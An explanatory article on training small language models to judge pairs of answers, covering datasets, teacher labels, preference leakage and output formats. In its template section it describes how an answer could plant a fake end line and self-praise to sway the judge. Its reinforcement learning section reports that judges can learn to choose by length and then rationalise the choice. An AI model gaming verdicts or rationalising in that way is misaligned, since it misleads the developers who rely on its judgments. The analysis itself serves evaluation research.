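# Fine-tuning language models to judge pairs of answers

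## What a fine-tuned pairwise judge does

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers constantly need to know whether one version of a model answers better than another, and since 2023 they have increasingly used another language model, called a judge, to decide. A pairwise judge receives a question and two answers in a single prompt and outputs a verdict on which answer is better or, where the format allows it, a tie. Many judges also score each answer and write an explanation.

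Any capable chatbot can judge a pair of answers on request. A fine-tuned judge is a model that has had further training on examples of judging. It is usually fairly small and has open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour and run it on their own machines.

### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A multiple-choice test needs no judge, because a few lines of code can compare the model's answers with a key. Most of what people ask chatbots has no key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces 80 test questions for chat assistants, one of which asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Two good posts may hardly share a sentence, so code can't grade them by checking for a match.

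The older way around the problem is to write a reference answer, assumed to be good, and measure how much of its wording a model's answer shares. ROUGE and BLEU, two metrics from translation and summarisation research, work this way. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example of how badly this can fail. The Rosslyn Mountain Boys were a band with two albums of their own, and the question is how many albums they would have produced if they had produced two more. Answer 1 is "4". Answer 2 is the unfinished sentence "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The reference answer is 23 words long and gives the total as "four albums".

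ROUGE-1 combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The score is 2PR/(P + R). All four words of answer 2 occur in the reference, so P = 1 and R = 4/23, which gives 8/27, or 0.30. The digit "4" does not match the word "four", so the correct answer gets 0.00. BLEU also scores answer 2 above the correct answer (0.52 against 0.00), and so does BERTScore, a newer metric that uses a small language model to compare meanings (0.76 against 0.62). The judge that Zhu and his co-authors trained gave 10 to the correct answer and 1 to the fragment, with the explanation that the fragment was incomplete.

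This example makes the judge look a little better than it should, because the question has one right answer and a script that treated "4" and "four" as equal could have graded it. Overlap fails for a deeper reason on questions like the Hawaii one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *PandaLM* that an answer can be more similar to a human-written reference without following the instructions any better.

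Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but also exceptionally slow and costly; they paid their raters about $35 an hour. They then checked how far GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could stand in for the raters. On first-turn questions, counting only votes for a clear winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. The famous finding that a model can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other therefore partly reflects how often people disagree.

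### One answer at a time, or two

The alternative to pairwise judging is pointwise judging, in which the judge grades one answer on its own. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write both as one function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the C's are the candidate answers and R is the result. In this notation, n is 1 for pointwise judging and 2 for pairwise judging.

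*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise scoring when every candidate needs its own score, and pairwise scoring for ranking. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair takes 15 comparisons per question for six models and 190 for twenty. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss slight differences between answers and to give scores that drift when the judge model changes.

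Later evidence mostly supports the first worry. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language-model judges on descriptions from a task with a known reward, so the true order was known. Both were more accurate when they compared two descriptions than when they scored each alone. The stronger judge's scores clustered at the ends of the scale (274 descriptions received 0 and 731 received 9), so about half the pairs were ties. Comparison seems to matter most for small models. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) measured small open models against a stronger model's ratings and found that they graded single pieces of reasoning at close to chance but were still fairly reliable when comparing pieces.

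Comparing answers is not always better than grading them singly. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 reached 85% agreement with experts on clear winners with either method, and single grading did worse only when ties were counted. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, since a judge often has to pass or block a single step with no second step to compare it with.

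### Three ways to get a judge

The easiest way to make a language model judge pairs of answers is to prompt it with an instruction that describes the task and the output format, without changing the model. In 2023 this worked with GPT-4 and failed with small open models. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs broke the required format, depending on the prompt. When the order of the two answers was swapped, it picked the same answer in at most 16.2% of cases.

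Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the target output for each training prompt more probable, token by token. These targets commonly come from a stronger model, called the teacher. PandaLM learned from GPT-3.5 and JudgeLM from GPT-4. The student model learns to imitate the teacher's entire judgment, including the phrasing of its explanation. On JudgeLM's test questions, Vicuna-13B failed 77% of the time before fine-tuning, typically because it did not produce a pair of scores, while the fine-tuned versions never failed.

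Reinforcement learning needs only a label for the better answer, not an example explanation. The model writes its own judgment, a program compares the verdict with the label, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, give the usual reward as 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a sound argument for the right answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RightDiff* that a judge trained this way can learn to choose by length or formatting and then write a plausible rationale for the choice.

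### The contrast with a scalar reward model

Scalar reward models came before judges. They also start from a language model, but they output only a single number for each answer. Developers use them to train chatbots to write answers that score higher. To compare two answers, a reward model scores each separately, and the higher score wins. *JudgeBench* (2024) used this method to run reward models on the same test as judges. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the kind that writes text "generative", since the score has to be extracted from a written critique. They also list a mixed kind that produces a critique and a separate number.

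Because the judge writes text, it can work through a maths problem before it decides, and a person can read its reasoning and object. It can also judge the same pair many times with some randomness, so its verdicts can be put to a vote, whereas a scalar model generally returns the same number every time. Voting may improve accuracy only slightly. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) had their 70-billion-parameter judge write 32 judgments per pair instead of one, and accuracy on a large preference benchmark rose from 69.6% to 70.4%.

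The two kinds also overlap, because the probability a judge assigns to its verdict token can be used as a score. *RRC* (2026) tried this with a pointwise judge and found that most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes them poor at separating answers of similar quality.

Judges that write text and scalar models, which output only a score, are closer in accuracy than one might expect. Chen and colleagues compared models on two collections of answer pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench; the second tests whether style can mislead a model about content. ArmoRM, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.1% across the two. All seven earlier fine-tuned judges in the comparison scored lower, the best at 78.3%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, a general model given only a prompt, scored slightly higher at 79.6%, and the new RightDiff judge, which is the same size as ArmoRM, reached 81.1%.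 ArmoRM's high average came from RewardBench, where it scored 90.4% against RightDiff's 86.1%. On RM-Bench it scored 67.7% against RightDiff's 76.1%, and GPT-4o and six of the seven earlier fine-tuned judges also outscored it. Writing seems to help most when the wrong answer is polished.

### Why train an open model

Training a judge can be worthwhile even if a commercial model judges well when prompted. Wang and colleagues wanted to choose training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, by training many variants of a model and comparing their answers. This takes a great many judgments, and paying a provider for each adds up. It also means sending the data to an outside company, which some organisations cannot do. Providers also change their models without publishing full change logs, so a comparison may not be repeatable a few months later.

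Zhu and colleagues gave much the same reasons and added speed. Their 7-billion-parameter judge took 3 minutes to judge 5,000 answer pairs on eight A100 graphics processors when it output only scores, and 50 minutes when it also wrote explanations. Reproducibility is probably the most durable of these arguments, since prices fall but a downloaded model stays the same, including its mistakes.

A newer argument is that a general model's standard for a good answer may differ from the one a particular application needs. Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on six narrow yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response contains invented facts. The trained model averaged 90.4 on a 100-point accuracy measure (macro-F1), up from 74.5 without training. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three large models they prompted, scored 78.6. The judging was pointwise, each criterion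 had its own add-on to the model, and the test items came from the same datasets as the training items. The result therefore supports specialising a small model but is little evidence of how well such a model works elsewhere.

### From prompted GPT-4 to reinforcement learning

A June 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues made the prompted GPT-4 judge a standard tool. Its appendix describes an early fine-tuned judge, a Vicuna-13B trained on 20,000 human votes to output only "A", "B" or "tie". Excluding ties, it agreed with human votes 85.5% of the time.

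PandaLM appeared the same month and JudgeLM later that year, and both can still explain their verdicts in writing. PandaLM outputs a verdict, a short reason and its own reference answer. JudgeLM outputs two scores, which determine the verdict, and then an explanation if the user wants one. *FairJudge* (2026) groups the two as judges for fixed evaluation settings and contrasts them with Prometheus and Auto-J, also from 2023, which moved towards finer-grained judging by explicit criteria.

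Judges then began to handle several tasks. Prometheus 2 (2024) merged the weights of two models, one trained to grade single answers and the other to compare pairs. SFR-Judge, from the same period, was one model trained to compare pairs, rate single answers and classify. After supervised fine-tuning, it went through preference training, which takes a better and a worse judgment of the same case and makes the model more likely to produce the better one.

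In 2025 reinforcement learning became the main training method, with J1 and the DeepSeek-GRM models of Liu and colleagues among the early examples. By September 2026 Hong and colleagues described rewarding the correct verdict as the dominant way to train a judge. Supervised fine-tuning often became the first stage of training instead. RightDiff, from November 2026, starts with 50,000 written judgments to teach the form of a judgment, then uses reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult pairs.

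| Judge | Year | Base model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 2023 | LLaMA | supervised, GPT-3.5 as teacher |
| JudgeLM | 2023 | Vicuna, 7 to 33 billion parameters | supervised, GPT-4 as teacher |
| Prometheus 2 | 2024 | Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B | supervised, two models merged |
| J1 | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | reinforcement learning |
| RightDiff | 2026 | Qwen3 4B and 8B | supervised, then reinforcement learning |

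The base models have changed more in type than in size. PandaLM started from LLaMA, which had only been trained to continue text. Developers now tend to start from models that already follow instructions and can often reason at length before answering. In 2026 they have frequently used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues chose the plain instruction-following versions over the long-reasoning ones to keep each judgment quick.

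## Collecting questions, answer pairs and judgments

Training a judge starts with a set of judging cases, whether the developer uses supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The developer has to choose the questions, the models that answer them, a way of pairing the answers, a source of labels and a rule for throwing out bad cases. The datasets used to train PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J differ considerably in these respects. Auto-J is a 13-billion-parameter judge that Li, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2024).

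| | PandaLM | JudgeLM | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 52,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset | 105,000 from four public datasets | mostly real user queries, in 58 scenarios |
| Answers | five models of about 7 billion parameters | 11 open models, plus the reference answer | those already in six public preference datasets |
| Labels | GPT-3.5: verdict, reason and a reference answer | GPT-4: two scores and an explanation | GPT-4: verdict and critique, checked against a human label |
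| Pairwise training data | 300,000 examples | 100,000 questions | 3,436 examples |

### Labels from a stronger model

Wang and colleagues built PandaLM to compare training settings. To produce the answers, they fine-tuned five base models of similar size (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia) on the same instructions with the same settings, so no model had an advantage in size or fine-tuning. Five models give ten possible pairs of answers per question, so 52,000 questions can supply 300,000 examples.

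GPT-3.5 labelled the pairs. The prompt told it to consider correctness as well as conciseness, clarity, completeness, formality and how well each answer followed the instruction. Handwritten rules then removed invalid outputs. Even with careful prompts, GPT-3.5's verdict sometimes depended on which answer came first, so Wang and colleagues also dropped every pair on which the verdict changed when the answers were swapped. This filter needs no human and removes labels that mostly reflect the order. It probably also makes the dataset easier than real judging, because the verdict is most likely to change when two answers are about equally good.

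For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues drew questions from a wider range of sources: Alpaca-GPT4, Dolly-15K, GPT4All-LAION and ShareGPT. They used scripts to remove items whose reference answers were plainly wrong, irrelevant or harmful. For each remaining question, they collected answers from 11 models, added the reference answer to the pool and drew two answers at random. A pair can therefore contain a fragment from a weak model and a polished reference answer, so the gaps in quality are probably wider than in PandaLM's data.

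GPT-4 scored both answers from 1 to 10 and explained the scores. It did this twice for each question, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without, and its scores and judgment usually changed between the two. Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 questions for training and kept 5,000 for validation. They labelled the validation pairs themselves, without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, then compared the two sets of labels. The training data cost about $4,000, or 4 cents a question. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, so Zhu and colleagues allow only academic use of the dataset.

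JudgeLM compared the two datasets by training the same base model, LLaMA-7B, on each. The model agreed with GPT-4 on 68.6% of JudgeLM's validation pairs after training on PandaLM's 300,000 examples, and on 71.3% after training on only 3,500 of JudgeLM's. The test favours JudgeLM's data, since the test questions come from the same collection as JudgeLM's training questions and GPT-4's verdicts count as correct. The model trained on PandaLM's data was more consistent, picking the same answer after the order was swapped in 74.8% of cases, against 69.6% for the model trained on JudgeLM's. PandaLM's filter may be part of the reason.

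### Human votes as a filter

To build Auto-J's dataset, Li and colleagues gathered public datasets in which each query comes with two answers and a human label (first, second or tie). They trained a classifier to sort the queries into 58 scenarios, such as email writing and maths reasoning, and wrote 332 criteria for these scenarios. GPT-4 then compared each pair of answers using the relevant criteria, and the researchers discarded examples where its verdict contradicted the human label. They kept at most 100 examples per scenario, which stopped common kinds of query from crowding out rare ones, and added 960 examples of pointwise judging.

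The criteria do not appear in Auto-J's own training prompts. In early experiments, models given the criteria often just paraphrased them, so Li and colleagues left them out and had the model learn them from GPT-4's critiques.

Discarding pairs where GPT-4 disagrees with the human label can remove much of the data. On Auto-J's test set of 1,392 pairs, GPT-4 matched the human label only 61.9% of the time. If the training pairs were similar, the filter rejected almost four in ten. In effect, the human label determines the verdict and GPT-4 supplies the argument for it. The rejected pairs include GPT-4's mistakes and careless human votes, but also cases on which reasonable people differ, so the remaining training data contains few such cases.

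### Building the winner into the pair

A developer can avoid relying on the teacher's verdict or a human vote by producing a pair in which one answer has to be worse. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) does this by altering the question. A language model answers the original question, then writes a closely related but different question and gives a good answer to that one. If the original question asks for a plan for a cheap week in Rome, the altered one might ask for a weekend there with small children. The second answer is fluent and well organised, but it answers the wrong question, so the first should win.

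They took 20,582 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that a classifier had marked as reasoning tasks. Mixtral, an open model, wrote both answers to each prompt. To get written judgments without a stronger teacher, they had a model judge each pair 15 times and kept one judgment, chosen at random from those that picked the intended winner. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the pair. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the remaining judgments, used the improved model to judge the pairs again, and repeated the cycle, restarting the training from the original Llama model each time.

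After five rounds, accuracy on the RewardBench collection of answer pairs rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same method with human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 85.6%. However, agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench, the 80-question test for chat assistants, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

Pairs are simpler to build for maths problems. The developer samples many solutions from a model and checks the final answers against the key. A solution with the right answer becomes the winner and one with a wrong answer the loser. These labels can be unreliable, since a solution can reach the right number by faulty steps. *Self-Taught Evaluators* tested a single round of training on such pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category rose from 78.5% to 83.0%, compared with 81.6% for the WildChat pairs. On the harder chat questions, accuracy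 stayed at about 59% with the GSM8K pairs but rose to 70.6% with the WildChat pairs. A judge seems to improve most at spotting the kinds of mistake its training pairs contain.

J1, from 2025, combines the two constructions. Whitehouse and colleagues used 17,000 WildChat pairs with altered questions and 5,000 pairs from MATH, a harder maths dataset, and presented every pair in both orders. They reused the data from EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, so that any difference in results would come from the training method. No human had compared the answers. Each pair has a known winner, so a program can check the judge's verdict, as reinforcement learning requires.

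The results again suggest that training on constructed pairs improves a judge's assessment of correctness more than its prediction of human preferences. The 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.9% on a set of pairs whose labels depend on correct answers, up from 65.7% for the Llama model it started from. On pairs labelled by human preference, it scored 66.3%, up only slightly from 65.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by about four points on both sets, so constructed pairs may still help a weaker starting model predict preferences.

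### Counterfactual pairs and the auditor

An altered question makes the losing answer wrong in a rather obvious way. Counterfactual pairwise augmentation, the method Zangooei and colleagues used to train Qwen3-8B on their six criteria, is meant to produce a narrower contrast between the answers. It starts from a pointwise example, which has a query, one response, a criterion and a label for whether the response meets the criterion. A model called the synthesizer then answers the same query with a response that should get the opposite label. If the original response contains invented facts, for instance, the new one should contain none. The two responses form a pairwise example in which the judge has to choose the one that meets the criterion.

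The synthesizer, the model asked to write a bad answer, may write a good one by accident, so a second model, the auditor, compares the two responses in both orders. The pair is accepted only if both verdicts match the original label. Otherwise the synthesizer tries again, up to a fixed number of times, after which the program drops the item. Judging from the sizes of the training sets, about nine in ten items ended up with an accepted pair. The synthesizer was DeepSeek-V3.2 and the auditor was DeepSeek-R1. Zangooei and colleagues wanted the auditor to be a different model from the one being trained, unlike in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, where the model being trained also selects which judgments to keep. But the synthesizer and auditor come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes.

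Ideally the two responses differ only on the criterion and match in style, length and topic. The published example, about how to pickpocket a stranger, doesn't meet this standard. The original response gives two sentences of instructions. The counterfactual is about 50% longer and consists of a refusal and safety advice, so a judge could tell the two responses apart by tone alone.

Adding the new pairs to the original training examples raised the average macro-F1 by 2.5 points, from 87.9 to 90.4. The gain was largest for hallucination (4.7 points). For safety leakage, which covers harmful or inappropriate content, the gain was within the variation between runs. Correctness improved by 3.3 points, but the same question could appear in both the training and test sets with different answers, so an invented wrong answer in training might resemble the real wrong answer in the test.

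All of these tests were pointwise, so they show that pairs can improve a judge of single answers. It is still unknown whether the same pairs would make a better pairwise judge, but the method for making and checking them applies directly to pairwise judging.

### How good are the teacher's labels?

Most written judgments still come from a teacher, so the teacher's errors matter. Zhu and colleagues treated one person's verdicts on JudgeLM's pairs as correct. GPT-4 agreed with those verdicts in 84.48% of cases and a second person in 79.82%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can serve as a human-like teacher. With only two people, the result shows at least that GPT-4 agreed with the first person no less often than the second person did.

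Other test sets are less flattering.

| Pairs with human labels | Model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM validation set, one person's labels | GPT-4 | 84.5% |
| PandaLM test set | GPT-4 | 66.5% |
| PandaLM test set | GPT-3.5 | 63.0% |
| Auto-J test set | GPT-4 | 61.9% |

The PandaLM figures are the most worrying, because the human labels are unusually consistent. Three trained annotators independently labelled 2,500 pairs, and Wang and colleagues removed the pairs on which they strongly disagreed, leaving about 1,000. The annotators' agreement on these averaged between 0.85 and 0.88 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. So GPT-3.5, PandaLM's teacher, disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs they found fairly clear. The swap filter was therefore necessary, but it cannot catch a mistake that GPT-3.5 makes in both orders.

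The differences between test sets probably come more from the pairs than from GPT-4. JudgeLM's random draws from a mixed pool produce many easy comparisons. In Auto-J's test set, people judged 27% of the pairs to be ties, and GPT-4 and human experts also disagreed on ties in the 2023 MT-Bench study. A figure for teacher reliability is hard to interpret without a description of the pairs used to measure it.

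A trained judge can also agree with people more often than its teacher does. The 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM agreed with the first human annotator in 90.72% of cases, six points more than GPT-4, whose judgments it had learned from. If a teacher's errors are scattered, training on 100,000 of its judgments may average many of them out, but it would not remove a consistent preference.

Some developers train a judge without grades from a stronger model. In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) gave a model a reference answer and had it grade its own answers, then adjusted each grade by how similar the answer was to the reference. The resulting judge is pointwise, meaning it grades one answer at a time. When it graded answers without a reference, its scores followed GPT-4's more closely than those of judges trained on GPT-4's grades.

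### Preference leakage

A judge model might consistently prefer answers like its teacher's. Zhu and colleagues tested for this by having JudgeLM, whose teacher was GPT-4, compare answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 won 59.0% of the comparisons and lost 16.2%, and the rest were ties. They checked 500 of the wins and judged GPT-4's answer to be better in 482. This is reassuring, but they checked only wins, and GPT-4 was the stronger model anyway.

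Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, ran a more controlled test of whether a judge favours models that learned from a model related to it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of the smaller models that had no instruction training, because such training might have passed on another model's habits. This gave three students of each type, differing only in whose answers they had learned from. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

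To measure the bias, let W(i, j) be the win rate of model i's student when model j is the judge, and let A(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score is the mean of (W(i, i) − A(i))/A(i) and (W(j, j) − A(j))/A(j). In one comparison, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini as judge. The average is 45.95%, so the student's win rate with GPT-4o as judge was 19.9% above its average. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o as judge, so its win rate with Gemini as judge was 16.9% above its average. The leakage score is therefore 18.4%.

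Averaged over the two question sets, the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini they were 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread. But every large score involves Gemini, and the measure doesn't show which of two judges is biased. GPT-4o and Llama may also prefer similar answers. If so, using one to judge the other's students would give little protection.

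The effect was larger when the judge was more closely related to the model that produced the training data. In the Mistral experiments with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the same model wrote the training answers and judged. It was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts, when the answers came from a model that had itself learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. Supervised fine-tuning of the student on the related model's answers gave 23.6%, while preference training on its verdicts gave only 5.2%. Mixing in other data reduced the effect in proportion, but there was no threshold below which the related model's data was safe.

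The judges do not seem to recognise their students, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained for the task, however, told the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time. The cues are largely in the style and layout. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it nearly as much.

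Li and colleagues also tested remedies with GPT-4 as the judge, using human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student model, such as Vicuna, trained on outputs from GPT-4 or its relatives. They measured bias as the share of the student's true losses that GPT-4 turned into wins, minus the share of the student's true wins that it turned into losses. An unbiased judge would score 0, and GPT-4 scored 17.8. Changing the prompt (18.3) and paraphrasing the answers (18.7) did not help, despite the earlier success with rewriting. Reasoning step by step before the verdict helped a little (15.6). Contextual calibration, which estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and corrects its scores afterwards, made the only large improvement, to 7.3.

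These experiments used general models as judges and did not include a judge fine-tuned on a teacher's verdicts, although Li and colleagues count such a judge as related to its teacher by inheritance. JudgeLM would be an obvious one to test. GPT-4 was its teacher and supplied some of its reference answers, and its base model, Vicuna, was trained on outputs of OpenAI's models. A developer comparing models trained on GPT-4's answers would be safer with a judge whose teacher is unrelated to GPT-4, or with human labels to calibrate against.

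Training on constructed pairs offers some protection against a judge learning to favor one model's style. In the *Self-Taught Evaluators* data, Mixtral wrote both the winning and the losing answer, so favoring one model's style would not help the judge find the winner. Counterfactual augmentation pairs an existing response with one by DeepSeek, but the original labels are evenly split, so DeepSeek's response is the right choice about half the time.

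## The prompt template and the form of the output

A program must turn each judging case into text with a fixed layout before a model can learn from it. The prompt template is the text that stays the same in every case, with gaps for the question and the two answers. The output format sets what the judge writes in reply and in what order. A second program must find the verdict in that reply, so the format has to be easy to parse.

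### JudgeLM's template

Zhu and colleagues used the same template to collect GPT-4's judgments and to train JudgeLM on them, so the student learned to respond to the prompt its teacher had seen. The parts come in this order:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Role line | The judge is a helpful and precise assistant that checks answers |
| Question | The user's question, under its own heading |
| Reference answer | Optional, under its own heading |
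| Two answers | "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", each between a start line and an end line |
| Criteria | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail |
| Scale | One overall score per answer from 1 to 10, higher being better |
| Output order | A first line with only the two scores and a space between them, then an explanation |
| Warning | Avoid bias, and ignore the order of the answers |

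The start and end lines matter because an answer can run to several paragraphs with its own headings and lists. But they are ordinary text, so an answer could contain a fake end line followed by praise for itself, and the template has no guard against this.

The judge gives one overall score for all four criteria, and the template sets no weights. GPT-4's judgments in the training examples therefore determine whether a detailed answer with one error scores higher than a short correct one. In the version with a reference answer, an added phrase makes the reference the basis for the ratings.

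PandaLM's template is much shorter. It contains a task, two responses and an instruction to evaluate them and write a reference answer, but no criteria or scale. GPT-3.5 had the criteria in its prompt when it labelled the data, and PandaLM has to learn them from the labels.

The exact wording of the prompt may matter little if the judge is trained with it. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter J1 judge with two prompts. One left the judge fairly free in how it reasoned, and the other required it to plan its evaluation first and then carry out the plan. Each prompt scored higher on three of six tests, and the largest gap was 2.3 points.

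### From "8 6" to a verdict

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the task is to categorise a list of four flowers. Answer 1 gives each flower a category, such as "shrub" for lilac, while answer 2 only repeats the list. A version of JudgeLM scored them 8 and 6, so the first line of its output in the template's format is "8 6".

The program takes the first line, splits it at the space and converts the two pieces into numbers, s₁ = 8 and s₂ = 6. Then it applies the verdict rule:

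- if s₁ > s₂, answer 1 wins;
- if s₁ < s₂, answer 2 wins;
- if s₁ = s₂, the verdict is a tie.

Here answer 1 wins. The program doesn't need the explanation, so it can stop the model after the first line, but it must keep track of the order of the answers. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the two answers, this judge again gave 8 to the first and 6 to the second, despite the template's warning about order. The first line was the same, but now it meant that the bare list had won.

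The verdict rule doesn't cover an output without two scores, such as a paragraph that praises both answers. The developer has to decide whether to ask the model again, record a tie or leave the pair out. A looser program that searched the whole output for numbers might mistake the "1" in "Assistant 1" for a score, which would be worse than finding no score.

How missing judgments are counted affects the win rate. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs judges on several standard benchmarks and logs each run. One log covers 30 comparisons, with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing judgments. Its win rate of 14.3% is (3 + 1)/28, which counts each tie as half a win and drops the missing pairs. Counting the missing pairs as ties would have given 5/30, or 16.7%. Dropping pairs is harmless if failures are rare and random, but it skews the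 comparison if the judge tends to fail on long answers.

### Learning the format and learning to judge

Failures used to be common in small open models. Untuned Vicuna-13B failed on 77% of JudgeLM's validation questions, and the fine-tuned versions failed on none.

The fall from 77% to zero shows that the model learned the format. Zhu and colleagues report no agreement figure for untuned Vicuna, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning also made it a better judge. A model may well identify the better answer and still write a paragraph where the program expects two numbers.

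An experiment by Wang and colleagues on PandaLM's test set comes closer to separating the two. Untuned LLaMA also had trouble producing the required format, so they computed the probability it assigned to each of three continuations (response 1 is better, response 2 is better, or the two are similar) and took the most probable one as its verdict, instead of letting it write freely. This method produces a readable verdict for every model.

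| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 12.1% |
| LLaMA-30B, untuned | 31.4% |
| LLaMA-30B, untuned, five examples in the prompt | 42.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, not tuned for judging | 35.2% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% |

PandaLM-7B scored the same 59.3% when it wrote its verdict normally. The untuned models remained far behind even though they could not make format errors, so fine-tuning had taught PandaLM-7B more than the output format.

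It is hard to tell how much more, because the untuned scores are suspiciously low. Response 2 wins 472 of the 999 test pairs, so a program that always chose response 2 would score 47.2% and beat every untuned model in the table. LLaMA-7B scores 12.1%, close to the share of ties in the test set (10.5%), as if the model had chosen "similar" almost every time. That could happen if the sentence for a tie is simply more probable as a piece of text. It could also happen if the model always favours the response in one position and conflicting verdicts from the two orders count as a tie, as they do in PandaLM's main tests. Either way, the method still measures other tendencies of the model along with its judging skill.

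Today a developer can get readable output without any training. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, had general models write their judgments in JSON, a structured text format, and accepted only completions with the expected fields. They warn that weaker models may judge less well in JSON than in plain text. Newer base models also follow instructions better. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting to J1's training, they noticed no improvement. Learning the format was a large part of the benefit of fine-tuning in 2023 but is probably a small part now.

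### Verdicts, scores or both

PandaLM writes its verdict first ("1", "2" or "Tie"), then a short reason and then its own reference answer. In one training example, the task is to give an example of qualitative data. One response gives customer feedback and the other a customer review. The target output is "Tie", a sentence saying both are correct and similar, and a new answer that gives an interview transcript as the example.

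To test whether the reasons and references help, Wang and colleagues trained another PandaLM-7B on the verdicts alone. Its accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 59.3% for the original, and they conclude that the extra text helps the model understand the task. Since PandaLM writes the verdict first, this text could only have improved accuracy through training.

However, 47.2% is exactly the score a model would get by always choosing response 2. The other reported measures also fit a model that gives nearly the same verdict every time. This looks more like a failed training run than evidence that a judge has to write reasons. Zheng and colleagues' early Vicuna judge also learned from verdicts alone, and it agreed with human votes in most cases.

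JudgeLM outputs scores, and a program derives the verdict from them. One advantage is speed, because the scores take only a few tokens. On the same hardware, PandaLM took as long as JudgeLM did with explanations. In principle, a program could stop PandaLM early too, since its verdict also comes first.

J1 offers the cleanest comparison of output forms because its variants share a base model and training data. All of them reason first. Then PaV (pairwise with verdict) names the better answer, PaS (pairwise with scores) scores each answer from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place, and PaVS gives both scores and then a verdict.

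| | PaV | PaS | PaVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | verdict | two scores | two scores, then verdict |
| Earns the reward | correct verdict | higher score for the better answer | correct verdict only |
| PPE, human preference | 60.3 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.2 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
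| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 |

The figures are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter models. PPE is a large benchmark with one part labelled by human preference and one by correct answers. FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge notices that an answer breaks a constraint, such as a word limit. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders of the answers.

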